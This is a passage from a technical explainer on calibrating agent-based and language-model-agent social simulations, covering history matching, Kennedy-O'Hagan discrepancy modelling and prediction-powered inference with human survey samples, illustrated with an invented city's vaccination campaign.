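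Sometimes history matching rules out every setting. Many other methods would still return the least bad settings, leaving someone to notice that even those fit poorly. As Holden and colleagues explain, an empty set means either that the program contains an error or that the team has underestimated the discrepancy or the measurement error. The simulation may, for example, lack a process that mattered in the city. It would be a mistake to raise the discrepancy estimate until some settings survive, unless the team has an independent reason to think the estimate was too low.

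Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026), in *Model Capacity Frontier*, found something similar without using history matching. They simulated about 12,300 people leaving a university ceremony in a stadium and compared the simulated directions of movement with video. On their scale, 0 means the right direction, 1 perpendicular to it and 2 the opposite direction. With a conventional rule-based model, all 512 settings scored between 1.15 and 1.47. Changing the parameters could not fix this, because every agent always walked to the nearest exit. When a language model chose the destinations, the best score improved to 0.82.

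### Covasim, wave by wave

Covasim is an agent-based model of COVID-19 that more than a dozen countries used to plan their responses. Calibrating its first major application, to the Seattle area, took over 100,000 runs, or nearly 35 days of computing time. In *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching*, O'Gara, Kerr and colleagues (2025) repeated that calibration with 5,300 runs.

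They adjusted the same four parameters as the original team: the chance of transmission per contact, the reduction in transmission at work and in the community after 23 March 2020, the reduction in transmission in care homes, and how much more likely people with symptoms were to get tested. Forty values of each make 40⁴ = 2.56 million candidate settings. At about 30 seconds a run, running each once would take nearly two and a half years, but the emulators covered them all in minutes. Each wave used 50 settings, with 25 runs of each in the first wave and 20 in later ones. They compared the predictions with diagnoses, deaths and estimated active infections on particular dates.

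| Wave | Cutoff | Candidates left | Share of original volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 184,974 | 7.23% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 142,813 | 5.58% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 54,848 | 2.14% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 21,114 | 0.82% |

The first wave ruled out most of the discarded settings. The third used the same observed figures as the second, so the drop from 5.58% to 2.14% came from better emulators and a stricter cutoff, in unknown proportions. O'Gara and colleagues lowered the cutoff because the emulators had become more accurate, but the formula already accounts for emulator accuracy. Lowering the cutoff to 2.5 also raises the risk of discarding a good setting, with the upper bound for a single figure rising from 4.9% to 7.1%.

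A single best fit would have been misleading because, among the surviving settings, a higher transmission rate went with a larger reduction at work and in the community. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that transmission is 1.0 and restrictions cut it by 50%, or that it is 1.2 and restrictions cut it by 58%. Transmission during the restrictions is about 0.5 in both cases, so the data cannot distinguish them. Once the restrictions end, it returns to 1.0 in one case and 1.2 in the other.

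O'Gara and colleagues then searched the remaining region more finely and ran 50 of the resulting settings with new random numbers. The simulated diagnoses and deaths matched the records well. They call this an out-of-sample match, but the records were the same ones used for fitting, and only the random numbers were new. Their projections for the summer of 2020 matched the original study's conclusion that much more testing and contact tracing would have greatly reduced the spread. However, projected infections jumped sharply after the stay-at-home order ended and then fell quickly, and the original calibration appeared to follow the data more closely. The new method needed far less computation, but there is little sign that it predicted better.

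O'Gara and colleagues assumed no model discrepancy because many runs in the original study had matched the data. This was their most questionable choice, since a flexible model can match the data with false parameter values, so a match is weak evidence that the discrepancy is zero. They also assumed no observation error, expecting the testing parameter to absorb any under-reporting of cases. If it did, its value would partly describe the reporting system instead of how people behave. With both terms at zero, only the variance estimated by the emulator remained in the denominator. Adding a discrepancy term would have kept more settings, as they acknowledge, so the final 0.82% is probably too small. They say they would have reconsidered leaving the term out if no settings had survived, but that check would not detect a set that is too small without being empty.

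### What changes with language-model agents

As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply history matching directly to a simulation whose agents are language models. The implausibility formula would work unchanged, since it uses only an observed figure, a prediction and variances. The emulator is harder to adapt because it relies on similar settings giving similar results, and prompts are not points on a scale.

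*Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) illustrates this with a thought experiment about Frank Bass's 1969 model of how new products spread. If F is the share of people who have already adopted the product, the share who adopt it in the next step is (p + qF)(1 − F), where p is the influence of the media and q is the influence of imitation. With p = 0.01 and F = 30%, raising q from 0.15 to 0.20 raises the new adopters from 3.9% to 4.9% of the population. An emulator trained on the results for both values can estimate the result for 0.175 well.

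Zeng and colleagues then replace p and q with characters such as Novy, who loves new technology, and Stony, a cautious traditionalist. No prompt is exactly halfway between Novy and Stony, and similar prompts do not reliably give similar results. Ye and colleagues found that turning a paragraph into a list changed cooperation by 75 points.

The city's team could keep the prompts fixed and search only over numerical parameters, as Zhao, Li and Shirado did, but its conclusions would then hold only for those prompts. It could also repeat the whole procedure for each wording and combine the surviving sets, which would take several times as much computation. Sometimes the team could use less computation by turning a choice of wording into a number. For example, it might vary the share of agents whose persona includes "distrusts officials". An emulator can easily predict the result at 25% from runs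 at 20% and 30%, but it couldn't predict the effect of describing distrust in other ways.

Cost is the next obstacle. At the prices given earlier for a modest simulation of 100 agents, O'Gara and colleagues' 5,300 runs would cost $26,500 with the cheaper language model and $530,000 with the stronger one. Zhao, Li and Shirado ran each of their 512 rule-based settings three times, but for each version with a language model they could run only 16 settings, once each. They were varying seven parameters, so O'Gara and colleagues' target of at least ten settings per parameter would have required at least 70. With only one run per setting, they also could not tell how much of the difference between two settings was noise.

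Some researchers save money by replacing the language-model agents with a simpler model. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) fits a simple model to a few hundred to a few thousand decisions by a language model, then uses it to make the rest. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) tested a similar stand-in on a network of 10,000 agents. Opinions followed a qualitatively consistent course whether the stand-in made none, half or all of the decisions. This is encouraging, but qualitative consistency is too loose a standard for a team with a tolerance of two points. The team would have to measure the stand-in's error and add the variance of that error to the denominator of the implausibility formula.

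A new version of the language model can undo much of this work. *APS* (2026) reports that a stand-in generally needs new data and retraining when the language model or the prompt format changes. The same applies to the emulator. Discarded settings also need to be reconsidered, because a setting that fits badly with one version may fit well with the next. If the developer updates the model between the second and third waves, the team will unknowingly combine results from two different simulators. Using a downloadable model and storing a copy at the start prevents this.

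### Archetypes for 8.4 million New Yorkers

One existing design would suit history matching quite well. In *On The Limits of Agency in Agent-based Models*, Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025) simulated 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic with AgentTorch, a software framework for very large agent-based models. They used the language model GPT-3.5 to decide whether people isolated at home and whether they went to work. The model answered yes or no to a prompt that gave a person's age, gender, region and income, along with the recent number of cases, the months since the pandemic began and any stimulus payment.

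Querying the language model separately for every person would have taken far too many queries, so Chopra and colleagues grouped agents who would receive the same prompt into archetypes. The program queries the model a few times per archetype, treats the share of "yes" answers as a probability, and draws each agent's decision at random with that probability. If two thirds of the answers are "yes", about two thirds of the group go to work. In one test, about 400 queries produced a week's decisions for the entire city.

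Ordinary equations handled the rest, and calibration changed only three numbers in them: how easily infection passes between contacts, and two weights that relate the unemployment rate to people's willingness to work and to past unemployment claims. AgentTorch can calculate how a small change in each number would affect the error, so the program adjusted all three step by step to fit past infections and unemployment.

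Chopra and colleagues then compared forecasts for later weeks. The mean squared error for infections was 95 with archetypes, 2,915 with hand-written rules, and 4,312 with a separate query for each agent. For unemployment, the errors were 25, 41 and 57, in the same order. The separate-query version may have done poorly because it had only 300 agents, since each version with a language model was limited to 300 queries per step. GPT-3.5's training data may also have covered the period, which began in December 2020, and Chopra and colleagues acknowledge they have no solution to this contamination.

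Simulating millions of people does not remove the noise in the language model's answers, because everyone in an archetype shares the same estimated probability, including its error. With three queries per archetype, that estimate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and its standard error can be as high as 29 percentage points. This noise probably helps explain why results with GPT-3.5 improved significantly when Chopra and colleagues used more queries.

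The calibration also ends with one best set of three numbers. *Large Population Models* (2025), which describes related work, warns that several sets of values may fit the same data, so modellers need to estimate the uncertainty. History matching could do this here because the prompts are fixed, only three numbers vary and the runs take relatively little compute. The invented city's team could copy the design, but it would have to give up its agents' free-form messages, which make every prompt different. An agent might instead learn only what share of its acquaintances have had the vaccine, rounded to the nearest 10%.

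### Testing the method on simulated data

The closest published work to history matching for LLM agents may be *Testing, not presuming, adequacy* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026). It studied a Japanese market for second-hand luxury goods, divided into four groups of buyers. A language model wrote the brand preferences of twelve personas once, at the start. A conventional program then drew purchases from those preferences, using five adjustable numbers. Shao and colleagues trained a neural network on thousands of simulations to estimate which values of those numbers could have produced a given pattern of purchases. The result is a posterior, a probability distribution over the values given the data.

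They checked the estimates with simulation-based calibration, which tests whether a method's stated uncertainty is right and, despite its name, adjusts nothing. The researcher picks a setting at random, runs the simulation, and treats the output as if it were real data. The researcher then uses the method to draw a few hundred values from its posterior and ranks the true value among them. After many repetitions, every rank should be about equally common. If the true value too often falls near the top or bottom, the method is overconfident. *OneFlowSBI* (2026), for example, repeats this 1,000 times and ranks each true value among 399 samples.

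Shao and colleagues' method did reasonably well, although it was overconfident about one of the five numbers. But the simulation did not match the real data. They measured how far each network of purchases lay from the centre of the simulated ones. Depending on the group of buyers, 95% of simulated networks lay within about 6.1 to 6.5 units of the centre, while the real networks typically lay 9.9 to 11.2 units away. This is much like history matching ruling out every setting. Adding a parameter for the general price level narrowed the gap but did not close it in any of the four groups. A method can therefore pass simulation-based calibration even though the simulation cannot reproduce the real data.

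*Multi-Agent LLM Simulation as Approximate Posterior Inference Demands a Probabilistic Calibration Standard*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes making such checks routine. Researchers usually report the mix of strategies among their agents as if they had measured it directly. The paper argues that they are drawing samples from a posterior over the population's hidden characteristics, given the environment and the prompts, and should follow the standards of statistical inference.

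It supports this with three small experiments on a stylised population of 25 agents whose true mix of strategies was known. At the correct temperature of 1, the total variation distance from the true mix fell from 0.21 to 0.008 over 100 rounds. At a temperature of 3, the distance settled at 0.057, so running the simulation for longer made the answer more precise but still wrong. Simulation-based calibration detected the error. Its measure of unevenness in the ranks, which should stay below 16.92, was between 5.2 and 9.9 with the correct temperature and between 1,571 and 1,727 with the wrong one.

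The paper asks every study of this kind to do four things:

- summarise the posterior, including its uncertainty
- show how much the results depend on the assumptions made before seeing the data
- run simulation-based calibration
- assess whether the data can distinguish between different parameter values at all.

*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) gives reason to doubt the premise. It warns that repeated sampling from a language model resembles Bayesian statistics but isn't, and that accurate predictions do not imply a realistic spread. The temperature experiment supports this warning, since changing the temperature setting changed the answer even though the population stayed the same. This effect was easy to detect because the true mix was known, but it never is for a real city.

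The four requirements are still useful to someone who rejects the premise, and the city's team can adapt them to history matching with little extra work. The team takes one of its existing runs, leaves that run's setting out when fitting the emulator, and treats the run's twelve figures as the city's record. The discrepancy is zero because this record comes from the simulation, but the variation between runs still counts because the record is a single run. The team then checks whether the setting that produced the record survives, and repeats the test with other runs. If the true settings are often ruled out, the emulator is unreliable or the cutoff is too strict. If they survive along with nearly all the other settings, twelve monthly figures are too few to tell the settings apart.

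## Modelling the gap between simulation and reality with the Kennedy-O'Hagan method

History matching represents the model discrepancy by a variance that the team chooses in advance. Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, calls this an implicit treatment, because it widens the uncertainty without describing the gap itself. An explicit treatment adds the gap to the equation as an unknown and estimates it from the data. The best-known method of this kind comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, who illustrated it with data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia. Its central equation is

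observation = simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + error.

For example, *Chapter 8 Calibration and Sensitivity* of Gramacy's textbook uses measurements of how long a plastic ball takes to hit the ground from 21 different heights. Here x is the height, which the experimenter knows, and θ is an unknown parameter, such as air drag. The discrepancy δ(x) is the effect, at each height, of everything the simulator leaves out, such as air currents and the ball's spin. The error is the inaccuracy of the timing.

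In the invented city, x is the month, together with anything else the team knows about conditions at the time, such as whether the mobile clinic was running. θ contains the simulation's numerical parameters. δ(x) is the number of points by which the simulation would miss that month's uptake even with the best θ, and the error covers mistakes in the register. (The original equation also multiplies the simulator's output by an unknown constant, but most later work leaves it out, as Sung and Tuo, in *A review on computer model calibration*, point out.)

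### Estimating θ and δ together

Kennedy and O'Hagan give the gap δ a Gaussian-process prior, the same kind of prior that emulators use for the simulator's output. Before looking at the data, the analyst assumes that the gap is probably close to zero, rarely exceeds a certain size, and changes gradually as x changes.

Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 0.2, the gaps at two neighbouring points have a correlation of 0.9, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.05. Two neighbouring misses of +0.1 each are then about four times as probable as misses of +0.1 and −0.1, because a smooth gap can easily produce the first pair but not the second. Ordinary least squares minimises the sum of the squared misses, so it treats the two pairs as equally good.

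The computer then estimates θ and δ together:

1. It takes a candidate value of θ and runs the simulator at every observed x.
2. It subtracts the results from the observations, which leaves a list of misses, r.
3. It calculates how probable those misses are if they consist of a smooth gap plus measurement error. This probability is proportional to exp(−½ rᵀK⁻¹r), where K is the table of variances and covariances that these two assumptions imply.
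4. It multiplies the result by the prior probability of that θ.
5. It moves to another candidate and repeats the process thousands of times, keeping candidates in proportion to their scores.

The result is many plausible values of θ, each with its own estimate of the gap δ. If the simulator is slow, an emulator replaces it. Kennedy and O'Hagan estimated the emulator together with everything else, but Gramacy prefers to fit it first, using only the simulator's runs. In a joint fit, errors in the emulator, θ and δ can offset one another and still match the observations.

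### The simple machine

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2014) shows what goes wrong without δ, using the example of a machine that converts effort x into work. The simulator predicts that the work done is βx, where β is the machine's efficiency and has a true value of 0.65. It ignores friction, which wastes a growing share of the effort as x increases. The real machine produces 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). Although the simulator is wrong, β still has a real meaning, because it is the machine's efficiency at very low effort, where the losses disappear.

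Estimating β without a discrepancy term means fitting a straight line through the origin. With 11 noisy observations at efforts from 0.1 to 4, the estimate was 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029, which put the true value about 3 standard deviations away. With 91 observations, the estimate was 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, which put the true value 6.6 standard deviations away. More data reduced the uncertainty without correcting the error, and with unlimited data the estimate would settle at 0.565 with no uncertainty.

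The estimate also depends on where the observations lie. Unlimited data on efforts from 0.1 to 2 would give 0.605, while efforts from 2 to 6 would give 0.529. A fixed property of the machine cannot change with the range, so a difference like this is a warning sign. The city's team could fit months one to six and months seven to twelve separately and compare the results, although with six figures in each half only a large difference would stand out. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding δ when the misses left after calibration follow a smooth pattern. That is sensible, but O'Hagan notes that even the simple machine's curve takes a lot of data to see, so the absence of a visible pattern proves little.

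When O'Hagan added δ with a Gaussian-process prior, the range of plausible values for β became much wider and no longer narrowed around the wrong value as data accumulated. The wider range better reflected the uncertainty about β, but the estimate still missed the true value of 0.65. *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026) reports a similar widening for a physical parameter in another model.

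### Why data alone cannot separate θ from δ

The table below shows the gap that would make the simulator match the machine exactly, for three values of β.

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | 0.62 | 1.18 | 1.70 | 2.17 | 3.00 |
| Gap if β = 0.65 (true) | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.25 | −0.43 | −0.90 |
| Gap if β = 0.565 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.39 |
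| Gap if β = 0.50 | +0.12 | +0.18 | +0.20 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

All three gaps are smooth curves, and each reproduces reality exactly when added to its own straight line. Any simulator can be made to match reality this way at any θ, by setting δ(x) = reality(x) − simulator(x, θ). Unlimited observations would reveal the sum of the simulator and the gap at every x in the range, but not how to divide that sum between them.

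The choice between values of β therefore depends on the prior. A prior that puts more weight on small gaps favours 0.565 over the true value here, because the gaps for 0.565 are mostly much smaller between 1 and 4. Sung and Tuo describe a general proof by Tuo and Wu that, as data accumulate, the most probable θ in a simplified version of the method converges to a value that depends on the prior for δ. Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, add that the prior may continue to influence θ however much data one collects. Kennedy and O'Hagan warned in 2001 that it is dangerous to treat a calibrated θ as an estimate of the true physical value.

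### Predicting inside and outside the observed range

Prediction inside the range of the data still works because it depends only on the sum of the simulator's output and the discrepancy term. At x = 2, the three values of β give 1.30 − 0.12, 1.13 + 0.05 and 1.00 + 0.18, all equal to 1.18. O'Hagan's predictions at x = 1.5 became more accurate with more data, even though the estimate of β stayed wrong. Collins and colleagues report that many still consider the method the gold standard for this kind of prediction.

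If the observations stop at x = 4, the Gaussian process has no information about the gap far beyond that point. Its estimate of the gap gradually returns to zero, leaving only the simulator's prediction. At x = 6, the real output is 3.0. The large-sample fit of 0.565 predicts 3.4, and the true β predicts 3.9. A β of 0.50, the furthest of the three from the truth, predicts exactly 3.0. Knowing the true β is therefore not enough for extrapolation, because the prediction also needs the unobserved gap of −0.90. O'Hagan found that the prediction interval at x = 6 was still acceptable when the model included δ, but that predictions got worse further out.

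His second example shows how large such errors can be. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. In reality, its temperature peaks at 12.2 units at time 2.24. O'Hagan fitted a slightly wrong simulator, without δ, to 91 observations from before time 1. It predicted a peak of 19.4 at time 5.0, with standard deviations of only 1.55 and 0.47. Using the first few months of a vaccination campaign to forecast where uptake will level off carries the same risk.

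### Constraining the gap

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014) address this by giving δ a more informative prior. Even without measuring the machine's friction, an engineer knows that friction can only waste effort and that the waste disappears at very low effort. They therefore required the gap δ to be zero and flat at x = 0, and falling at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5.

As the table shows, a β of 0.565 or 0.50 needs a gap that rises from zero, which contradicts the requirement that it start flat and then fall. A β of 0.70 needs a gap that falls steeply from the start, so the flatness condition counts against it. Only values near 0.65 remain plausible. But the constraints describe the gap at low effort, so predicting the output at x = 6 also requires knowing how friction grows.

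Later researchers have looked for methods that depend less on such knowledge. One such method, L2 calibration, defines the correct θ as the one that minimises the average squared distance between the simulator and reality. This makes θ identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine it. But for the simple machine, that value is 0.565. Li and Xiong (2022) argue in *Physical Parameter Calibration* that this definition suits a parameter with no real meaning, but that when the parameter does have one, it can give a value far from the truth.

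Another proposal, the orthogonal Gaussian process, allows only gaps that a small change in θ could not produce. Changing β adds a multiple of x to the simulator's output, so in the usual version the gap must average zero when weighted by x. The machine's true gap is negative at every effort above zero, so the method excludes it and again gives an estimate of 0.565.

Sung and Tuo report that using several outputs can also make θ much easier to identify. If the same θ affects both uptake and appointment bookings, a false value has to be offset by a suitable gap in each. But each output has its own unknown δ, so the analyst still needs a reason to think that such gaps are unlikely to occur together.

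Li and Xiong instead split the gap into the part that remains at the true θ and the part caused by using a wrong θ. They proved that θ is then identifiable if the analyst specifies the average of the first part over some range of x in advance. They set this average to zero by default when nothing is known about it. For the simple machine over efforts from 0.1 to 4, the default would give a β of about 0.575. The true average gap of about −0.15 would give 0.65, but the analyst would need to know the losses to specify it.

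*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) presents a more flexible version. In one artificial test, the parameter could lie between 1.5 and 3.5. The Kennedy-O'Hagan method's typical error was 0.49 with 11 observations and 0.54 with 61, hardly better than the 0.58 from picking a value at random. L2 calibration had a typical error of about 0.8 in both cases, and the new method had one of about 0.01. The new method also extrapolated better than L2 calibration, both in that test and on real measurements of mirrors for chip-making machines.

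However, the artificial test was unusually favourable, because the default average of zero was exactly right and the simulator's formula contained a squared term centred on the true parameter value. Real simulators rarely have these advantages. The mirrors are stronger evidence that extrapolation can succeed, but they follow well-understood physics, unlike simulated residents.

### Which settings of an LLM simulation have a true value

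O'Hagan distinguishes physical parameters, which have a true value, from tuning parameters, which exist only to improve the fit. This distinction applies directly to LLM agents. The physical parameters for the city include the average number of acquaintances a resident has, the share of residents who read the local news, and the number of days they wait for an appointment. A survey or the clinics' records could measure each of these without running the simulation.

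Temperature is only a tuning setting, because no fact about people determines its correct value. Hou and colleagues tuned theirs to match the starting level of hesitancy. Bullet points, an instruction to be stubborn, and the number of past messages in the prompt are also tuning settings in this sense. Adjusting them can improve predictions under conditions like those already observed. There is much less reason to expect the same settings to remain suitable after a policy change, because they may be compensating for an error that the policy alters.

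Some settings seem to describe the real population but act as tuning parameters once the team starts fitting them. Suppose a survey finds that 25% of the invented city's residents distrust officials, but the simulation fits the data best when 40% of the personas include "distrusts officials". This is probably because the language model makes distrustful agents too easy to persuade and calibration compensates by adding more of them, not because the survey missed distrustful residents. *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026) describes the general problem that minimising the distance between simulation and data forces the parameters to compensate for the simulator's faults.

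The team should therefore fix the share at 25%, or give it a narrow prior around the survey's result, and let the mismatch appear in δ. The simulation may then match the twelve monthly figures less closely, but the team will learn that something is missing from it. A new prompt or language model would require a new estimate of δ, just as it would require refitting an emulator.

### What could justify a prior on the gap

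The closest equivalent to the engineer's knowledge of friction is the record of how language models misrepresent people. Pew's finding that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between groups suggests one possible prior. Suppose the invented simulation predicts 72% uptake in high-trust neighbourhoods and 48% in low-trust ones, and earlier tests of the same model found simulated differences 1.5 times too large. The expected real difference is then 16 points instead of 24. If the overall average is right and the two groups are equal in size, the prior for δ would centre on −4 points for high-trust neighbourhoods and +4 for low-trust ones.

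This prior would not suit every topic or model, since Ratto's tests also found compressed differences. The factor of 1.5 would have to come from the same language model, with the same kind of prompt, on questions close to vaccination. Even then the prior should be wide, because a strict rule that real differences are always smaller would repeat the mistake of the orthogonal Gaussian process if the rule were false.

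Too little spread among agents is a more consistent finding, so a prior that expects people's willingness to vary more than the agents' is easier to defend. But a team with this prior still can't tell whether simulated uptake will be too high or too low. Simulated uptake may stall for lack of early adopters, as in the threshold example, or go too far for lack of holdouts. By contrast, an engineer who knows that friction wastes effort also knows the sign of the gap in output.

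Comparable cities could provide better information. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) fits ten related artificial systems together, so that what the analyst learns about the gap in one also informs the others. If the same frozen simulation overestimated the first three months of uptake in eight other cities, the team would have a reason to expect the same error here. (A sample of the city's own residents could correct some outputs more directly.)

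### Why a new policy usually lies outside the range

Another part of x is whether neighbourhood figures are published, which has been "no" in all twelve months. The data can therefore show the simulation's error without publication, but not with it. *Discussion*, a section of the documentation for the emulation program mogp-emulator, calls for particular care when using a model's match with past data to judge how far off it will be in the future.

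The Gaussian process can use the past gap to estimate the gap under the new policy only if someone assumes how strongly the two are correlated. Suppose the simulation predicts that publication will raise uptake by 4 points, and the past data show almost no gap without publication. If the prior standard deviation of the gap is 3 points and the correlation between the gaps with and without publication is c, the gap with publication has a remaining standard deviation of 3√(1 − c²). With c = 0.9, this is 1.3 points, so a 95% interval for the effect runs from about 1.4 to 6.6 points. With c = 0, it is 3 points, and the interval runs from about −1.9 to 9.9 points.

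Only the first interval practically rules out a fall in uptake, and neither shows whether the effect reaches the three points that would make publication worthwhile. The twelve monthly figures fit both values of c equally well, so the team has to justify its choice on other grounds, for instance by explaining why agents that respond realistically to news should also respond realistically to figures about their neighbours.

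Some new policies are closer to the data than this one. A second mobile clinic would resemble the one in month eight, and a modest increase in reminder letters might stay within the range the city has already tried. If another city had published its neighbourhood figures, or this one had published them for a few districts, the team could estimate the gap under publication instead of assuming it.

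## Correcting simulated results with a human sample

A team that can survey some of the people it simulates can measure the simulation's average error instead of assuming its size. The team can then use the human sample to correct the simulated results, which Hullman and colleagues call "statistical calibration". "Statistical correction" is a clearer name, because the simulation's settings don't change. Hullman and colleagues contrast this method with the more common practice of substitution, in which researchers show that simulated people resemble real ones in some respect, then use simulated answers in place of human ones on related questions. For example, one group found that language models reproduce human patterns in trust games and proposed using the models to study human trust more broadly.

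### Why resemblance does not justify substitution

Hullman and colleagues cite a test by Cui and colleagues in which language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects in 156 published studies. But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human results were not significant, so a researcher who had substituted models for human participants could not have told the real effects from the spurious ones.

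Even highly accurate simulated answers can bias an estimate if the errors are larger for some people than for others. In one demonstration, a language model's labels were 90% accurate, but a regression that used them in place of human labels gave an estimate that was off by about 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A researcher can rule out such errors only by collecting human answers, which the model's answers were meant to replace.

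### Prediction-powered inference

The best-known form of correction is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Suppose the invented city wants to know what share of its adults would accept a booster dose next winter, which the register can't show. The team would do the following (all figures are invented):

1. Draw 10,400 adults at random from the register, build an agent for each, and record every agent's answer.
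2. Choose 400 of these adults at random and ask them the same question. Of the 400 people, 62% say yes.
3. Look up the answers of the same 400 people's agents. Of these, 69% said yes, so the simulation is 7 points too high.
4. Take the average for the other 10,000 agents, 70%, and subtract the 7 points. The estimate is 63%.

The team could also have ignored the simulation and reported 62%. The corrected figure is one point higher because the 400 respondents' agents were slightly less willing than the other agents (69% against 70%). This suggests that the sampled residents happened to be slightly more reluctant than the rest, and the method adjusts for that.

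*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the formula for prediction-powered inference (PPI) is algebraically identical to a survey estimator published in 1976. Users can therefore draw on decades of survey research on when it works and how to choose whom to survey. One standard result is that a team should survey more people in groups where the simulation's errors vary more.

The method doesn't require the simulation to be accurate, but it does make other assumptions:

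- **The 400 are a random sample of the population the team wants to describe.** If the team invites 1,000 people and only the keenest 400 reply, the measured error may not apply to the rest. Weighting can fix this only for differences the team knows about.
- **People and agents answer the same question, and all the agents use the same version of the language model.** Mozer warns that providers often update models without notice, in which case the error measured on one version may not apply to answers from the next.
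- **The 400 answers have not influenced the simulation.** Otherwise the simulation may be overfitted to these 400 people, and the measured error will be too small for the other 10,000.

A team that wants to tune on its sample can use cross-fitting. It tunes on 200 of the people, measures the error on the other 200, then swaps the halves and averages the results.

Leakage is much less of a problem here than in a comparison with past data. The model's training data may include material about the city's vaccination campaign, but it can't include answers that the team has only just collected. Agents can also exchange messages, as long as the team finishes the run before drawing the sample. Each resident then has one fixed simulated answer, and choosing at random whom to survey is enough to make the correction valid.

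### What the simulation adds to 400 people

The gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between people's answers and those of their own agents. It also depends on how much weight the team gives the simulation. In the example, the estimate can be written as 62 + λ × (70 − 69), where λ is the weight. Setting λ to 1 gives the 63% above, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulation. With n people surveyed and N others simulated, the best weight multiplies the variance of the human-only estimate by

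1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N).

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) treats simulated answers as potentially informative observations alongside a human sample. It expresses the gain as an effective sample size, the number of people who would give an equally precise estimate without any simulation. At a correlation of 0.3, the variance factor is 1 − 0.09/1.04 = 0.913, so the 400 people give an effective sample size of 400/0.913, or about 438. The table shows other values, assuming that agents' answers vary as much as people's.

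| Correlation | Effective sample size with λ = 1 | Effective sample size with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 244 | 416 |
| 0.3 | 278 | 438 |
| 0.5 | 385 | 527 |
| 0.7 | 625 | 756 |
| 0.9 | 1,667 | 1,809 |

Using the full correction (λ = 1) makes the estimate less precise than the human answers alone unless the correlation between people's answers and their agents' answers is above about 0.5. The method has to estimate the average difference between the two sets of answers, and when they are only weakly correlated, that difference varies more from person to person than the human answers do. At a correlation of 0.3, the team's 400 respondents would give an estimate only as precise as 278 would without the correction. The best weight at that correlation is about λ = 0.29, which gives an estimate of 62.3%.

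The upper rows of the table are the realistic ones, since the digital twins described earlier had an average correlation of about 0.20 with their originals. That correlation would give 400 people an effective sample size of 416. At a correlation of 0.3, the survey's margin of error falls from 4.8 points to 4.5, while at 0.7 it would fall to 3.5. Simulating more residents hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would raise the effective sample size at 0.3 only from 438 to 440.

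A simulation with a badly wrong average can therefore be more useful than one with nearly the right average. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used 100 human answers to correct simulated answers to a US diet survey and two Pew opinion questions. On the diet survey, agents with personas based on people's earlier answers missed the average daily energy intake by 82%, while a model fine-tuned on earlier answers missed it by only 7%. After weighted correction, however, the personas raised the effective sample size by 14% and the fine-tuned model raised it by 3%. The personas presumably better predicted who eats more than whom, which is the only information the method uses.

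Across all three questions, the four ways of simulating answers had average errors of 35% to 86% before correction and about 3% to 5% after weighted correction. Some of the remaining error is due to chance, because the sample had only 100 people. Unweighted correction also reduced the errors, but it cut the effective sample size by 32% to 43% on average. Krsteski and colleagues conclude that a team with few human answers should use most of them for correction rather than fine-tuning.

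Larger samples show similar gains. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. Better models may raise these gains, but people's own inconsistency limits how far. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher who has surveyed enough people to measure the error reliably still needs the simulation. For the invented city, with 400 respondents and a likely gain of 16 to 38, the answer is probably no, unless the simulation already exists.

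### Correcting the results of an experiment

The same idea works for experiments, but each condition needs its own correction. Suppose the city randomly shows half of its 400 respondents a leaflet about the booster. The simulation overestimates willingness by 9 points among those who saw the leaflet and by 5 points among those who did not. If the team subtracts the average error of 7 points from both groups, the estimated effect of the leaflet will still be 4 points too high. Mozer shows that correcting each group separately removes this error, while surveying more people does not reduce it.

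*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) derives a family of such methods for randomised experiments. All of them give an unbiased estimate of the average treatment effect, however poor the predictions are. Some weight the simulation equally across conditions, while others use a separate weight for each condition. Another group uses the difference between the language model's predictions of how each simulated person would respond with and without the treatment. If an agent is too willing by the same amount in both cases, the error cancels.

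*Comparing Estimators Under Different Data-Generating Processes* (2026), part of the documentation for their mixedsubjects software, compares seven estimators on artificial data. When the predictions were pure noise, the human answers alone did best. Weighted methods were almost as precise, but unweighted correction had about two and a half times the variance. When predictions were much better in one condition than in the other, combining differences with separate weights cut the variance by 37%, compared with 23% for a single weight without differences. When each agent had a large error common to both conditions, using differences with a single weight cut the variance by 55%, compared with 38% without differences. Most of the artificial predictions were far better than those of real simulations, so these percentages are useful for choosing a method but not for predicting how much it will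 reduce variance in practice.

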